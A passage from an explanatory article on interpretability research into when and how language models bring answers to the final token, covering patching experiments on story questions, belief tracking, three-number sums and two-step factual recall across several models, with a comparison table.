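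The size of the late rise also depends on the prompt. When the prompt includes three worked examples, Olmo's last layers raise the chosen letter far above every other token. Without examples they don't, although accuracy is similar overall. Part of the rise therefore seems to reflect how likely the model is to answer with a letter at all, rather than which letter is right.

### Questions about a story

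In *Look Before You Leap: Universal Emergent Mechanism for Retrieval in Language Models*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) looked for a common order of events across many tasks. Ryu's study has the same main title but is a separate work. Variengien and Winsor built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks including story questions, translation, Python code and factual recall, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

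Their main experiment copies the final position's vector between two prompts. Suppose one prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the other tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. If we copy the vector from the Valencia prompt into the Bob prompt, the output of the 32-layer Pythia-2.8b depends on the layer:

| Layer of the copy | Output | What the copied vector controls |
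|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Bob | Nothing |
| Layers 15 to 16 | Paris | The question |
| After layer 27 | Valencia | The answer |

At layers 15 and 16, the model applies the copied question to its own story as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Of the 106 pairs of model and task that Variengien and Winsor tested, 98 had a layer at which the answer combining the copied question with the model's own context kept at least 70 percent of the right answer's normal probability. For questions about stories, these layers were between roughly 40 and 80 percent of the depth in every model. The clearest exception was a task that requires large models to continue an abstract pattern of letters.

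*Relation Before Entity* found the same order for facts and word forms, where the relation took effect before the entity, but here the answer comes from the story. In these models, the answer therefore generally seems to appear late, after the question, whether they retrieve it from the prompt or from their weights.

The question also reaches the final position suddenly. In Pythia-2.8b, the success rate for transferring it jumps from 0 to 100 percent between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the model interprets the question over several layers at earlier positions, and that attention then moves the result to the final position. If so, the model builds up its interpretation gradually before this sudden move.

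The 2023 preprint's closer look at Pythia-2.8b, which it calls preliminary, found that the heads supplying the answer vary from story to story. For example, when the city is Cusco, head L22H9 attends to it and raises its logit, but the head contributes little for other cities. An average over many cities would make L22H9 look unimportant, even if it were a main source of the answer on every Cusco prompt.

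### A pointer first, then the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, explain in more detail how a copied answer can arrive all at once. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes is in the cup. On their account, the model answers in four steps:

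1. While reading the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup alongside coffee's own mark, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the final position. Attention looks for the word with matching marks and brings back "second drink".
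4. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee", and copies the word itself to the final position.

Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback. The mark at the final position is a pointer, the matching mark beside the earlier word is an address, and the information that attention brings back is the payload. "Second drink" is the payload of one search and the pointer for the next.

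A head can perform this search because its attention weights depend on how well two vectors match. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the weight that the final position gives to position j is

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_j = (W_Q\,\hat{x}_{\text{final}})\cdot(W_K\,\hat{x}_j)$$

where W with indices Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Suppose a head would add 10 to a drink's logit if it gave that drink all its attention. Before the pointer arrives, "beer" and "coffee" both score 2, so the head adds 5 to each and neither gains a lead. Once "second drink" is at the final position, the score for "coffee" rises to 8. The softmax now gives "coffee" 99.8 percent of the attention that the two drinks share, and its lead jumps to almost 10. The head's matrices and the word "coffee" were there all along, but the head couldn't favour "coffee" until the pointer told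 the two drinks apart.

To find out when the search happens, Prakash and colleagues paired each story with another that has new drinks and introduces the characters and containers in the opposite order. In their example, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. They copied the final position's vector from the tea story into the coffee story. If the vector already contains the answer, the output should become "tea". If it contains only the pointer "first drink", the later layers should use that pointer to retrieve the coffee story's first drink, "beer".

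Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, so the answer reaches the final position between layers 52 and 56, a span of about 5 percent of the network's depth.

This result is much stronger evidence of sudden arrival than the switch in the invented ten-layer model, because a gradual build-up of "tea" wouldn't produce "beer", which is wrong for both questions. The vector at layer 52 may already have contained a little evidence for "tea", but less than the remaining layers added for "beer".

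The experiment shows when the answer reaches the final position, but not how many heads carry it there. It also shows that the claim that an answer wasn't in the model's working state beforehand can mean two things: the answer was missing from the final position, or it was missing from the whole model. Here, "coffee" was missing from the final position until late in the network, but it was present at an earlier position from the start.

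### Sums with no answer to copy

No earlier token contains the answer to "42 + 20 − 15 =", so the model has to compute it. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed as much of Llama-3-8B's computation as they could without stopping it from adding three numbers correctly.

In the first 15 of the 32 layers, the researchers replaced each position's vector with its average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This preserved the information that the prompt was a sum but removed anything the model might have worked out by combining its numbers. In the next two layers, the final position could attend to the other positions. After that, it could attend only to itself and to the marker that opens every text. This reduced model still solved 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model got right. Extending the averaging by one layer made its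 accuracy collapse.

The numbers can therefore move to the final position in just two layers. Five of the 64 heads in those layers were enough to keep accuracy at 95.5 percent, and three of the five attended mostly to the first, second and third number respectively. A few heads thus move the inputs to the sum suddenly, rather than its result.

The logit lens reliably ranks the answer in its top three only from around layer 24, seven or eight layers later. In the layers between, the final position in the reduced model receives no new information about the numbers, so the calculation must happen there. The answer appears in the outputs of MLP layers before any attention head consistently writes it, which suggests that MLP layers perform much of the calculation.

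Only two heads, L26H3 and L28H18, consistently rank the right answer near the top of their own output. Both attend mostly to the beginning-of-sequence token. That token can't attend to later ones, so its vector is the same on every prompt and can't contain the result. In the reduced model, the only other position the two heads can attend to is the final one, so they must be strengthening or rewriting a result that is already there. Heads that write the answer seem to do much the same in longer chains of reasoning.

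The reduced model shows that this route is enough for plainly worded sums, but not that Llama uses it for all arithmetic. On word problems and Python code, the reduced model solved at most 2 percent of the sums that the full model got right. Llemma-7B couldn't do sums without late attention. One reason may be that skipping attention also removes access to the opening marker, which Mamidanna and colleagues found to be severely harmful by itself.

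### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some factual questions combine recall with an intermediate step. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first identify Texas and then recall its capital. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) used the Jacobian lens to follow this prompt through the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B.

"Texas" was in the lens's top five at "Dallas" from layer 6. It appeared at the final position at layer 23, three layers before "Austin". The pattern was similar for the other US questions that Gemma answered correctly (25 of 46 in total). The state was readable at the city from a median of layer 7, but the logit lens didn't show it there until layer 22.

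They then tested which copy of "Texas" the model uses by replacing the part of the vector that the lens decodes as one state with the part for another. This produced the new state's capital in 92 percent of 40 pairs at the city's position in layer 21, but in at most 8 percent at the final position. On the Dallas question, replacing "Texas" with "California" at the final position made Gemma answer "California" rather than the capital, "Sacramento".

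Zahedi and colleagues conclude that Gemma works out the capital from the copy at "Dallas" and doesn't use the one at the final position. The successful edit supports the first claim well, but the second is less certain because the failed edit may have targeted the wrong direction in the vector. Replacing the whole vector at the final position with the one from a question about Oakland did change the answer when done at layer 25 or later. By then, the vector contained the information needed for the answer, though not necessarily in the form that the lens decodes as "Texas".

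The successful edit also helps show when the model gets from the state to its capital. If the vector at "Dallas" had already strongly favoured "Austin" at layer 21, replacing only "Texas" would probably have left the answer unchanged. The model therefore seems to recall the capital after layer 21, and "Austin" is readable at the final position by layer 26. This is better evidence for late retrieval of a stored fact than a jump under the lens would be, although it doesn't identify the heads or MLP layers responsible.

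Results were less consistent for questions about cities in other countries. In 77 percent of them, the capital became readable no later than the country. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised a shortcut from city to capital. Yet replacing the country at the city's position changed the answer to the new country's capital in 98 percent of cases, which would be surprising if the model relied mainly on the shortcut.

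The Dallas question comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both routes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's MLP neurons with 30 million units that are easier to interpret, called features, and traced how these influence one another. On one route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A second route, which skips Texas, also contributes.

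They tested this account by changing the features in Claude itself. Replacing the Texas features with California ones produced "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made it answer with other state capitals, while suppressing the features that promote capitals in general made it answer with words that weren't capitals. Claude therefore answers "Austin" partly because it's a capital and partly because it's linked to Texas, which resembles the additive recall in Pythia.

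Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why attention moved information about Texas when it did.

### When the intermediate answer wins

A late contribution can also make a two-step answer wrong. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about people, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model named the right person in 52.3 percent of cases and the intermediate person in 42.4 percent. In the Mozart example, the second kind of answer would be his mother, Maria, instead of his father, Leopold.

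The order of the words helps to explain this. When the model processes "mother", "spouse" hasn't appeared yet, so the vector at that position is the same as in the one-step question "Mozart's mother is", and the upper layers favour "Maria". In the failed cases, attention brings this information forward at around layer 28 of 32. By then, the lower layers that supply much of the stored information about Maria have already run. The remaining layers can use what attention brings forward to add some evidence for "Leopold", but it raises "Maria" more. The Dallas prompt avoids part of this problem because "capital" and "state" come before the city, so the model can use both when it processes "Dallas".

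Yu and colleagues also let lower layers read vectors from higher layers at earlier positions, which improved accuracy in four models across five datasets. Their explanation predicts an improvement, but the added mechanism has to be trained, so some of the gain might come from the training itself.

### How late the answers arrive

The table gives the layer where each answer arrives, divided by the model's total number of layers. Small differences between rows mean little, because some figures show when an answer becomes readable and others show when it controls the output. In *Relation Before Entity*, the one-step prompts, most of them factual, switched to the entity at about 63 to 89 percent of the model's depth, so copied and computed answers arrive about as late as recalled ones.

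| Task and model | Where the answer comes from | Arrival at the final position | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Olmo 7B | List of options in the prompt | Choice at 75%, letter at 81–91% | One head for the choice, a few heads for the letter |
| Question about a story, Pythia-2.8b | Story in the prompt | Between 50% and 84% | Attention heads that vary with the answer |
| Character's belief, Llama-3-70B | Story in the prompt | Pointer by 43%, answer at 65–70% | Attention, number of heads unknown |
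| Sum of three numbers, Llama-3-8B | Calculation at the final position | About 75% | MLP layers first, then two consistent heads |
| Capital of a city's state, Gemma-3-4B | State at the city's position, capital recalled later | 76% | Not identified |
| Wrong answer to a two-step question, Llama 2 7B | Intermediate person at an earlier position | About 88% | Attention |
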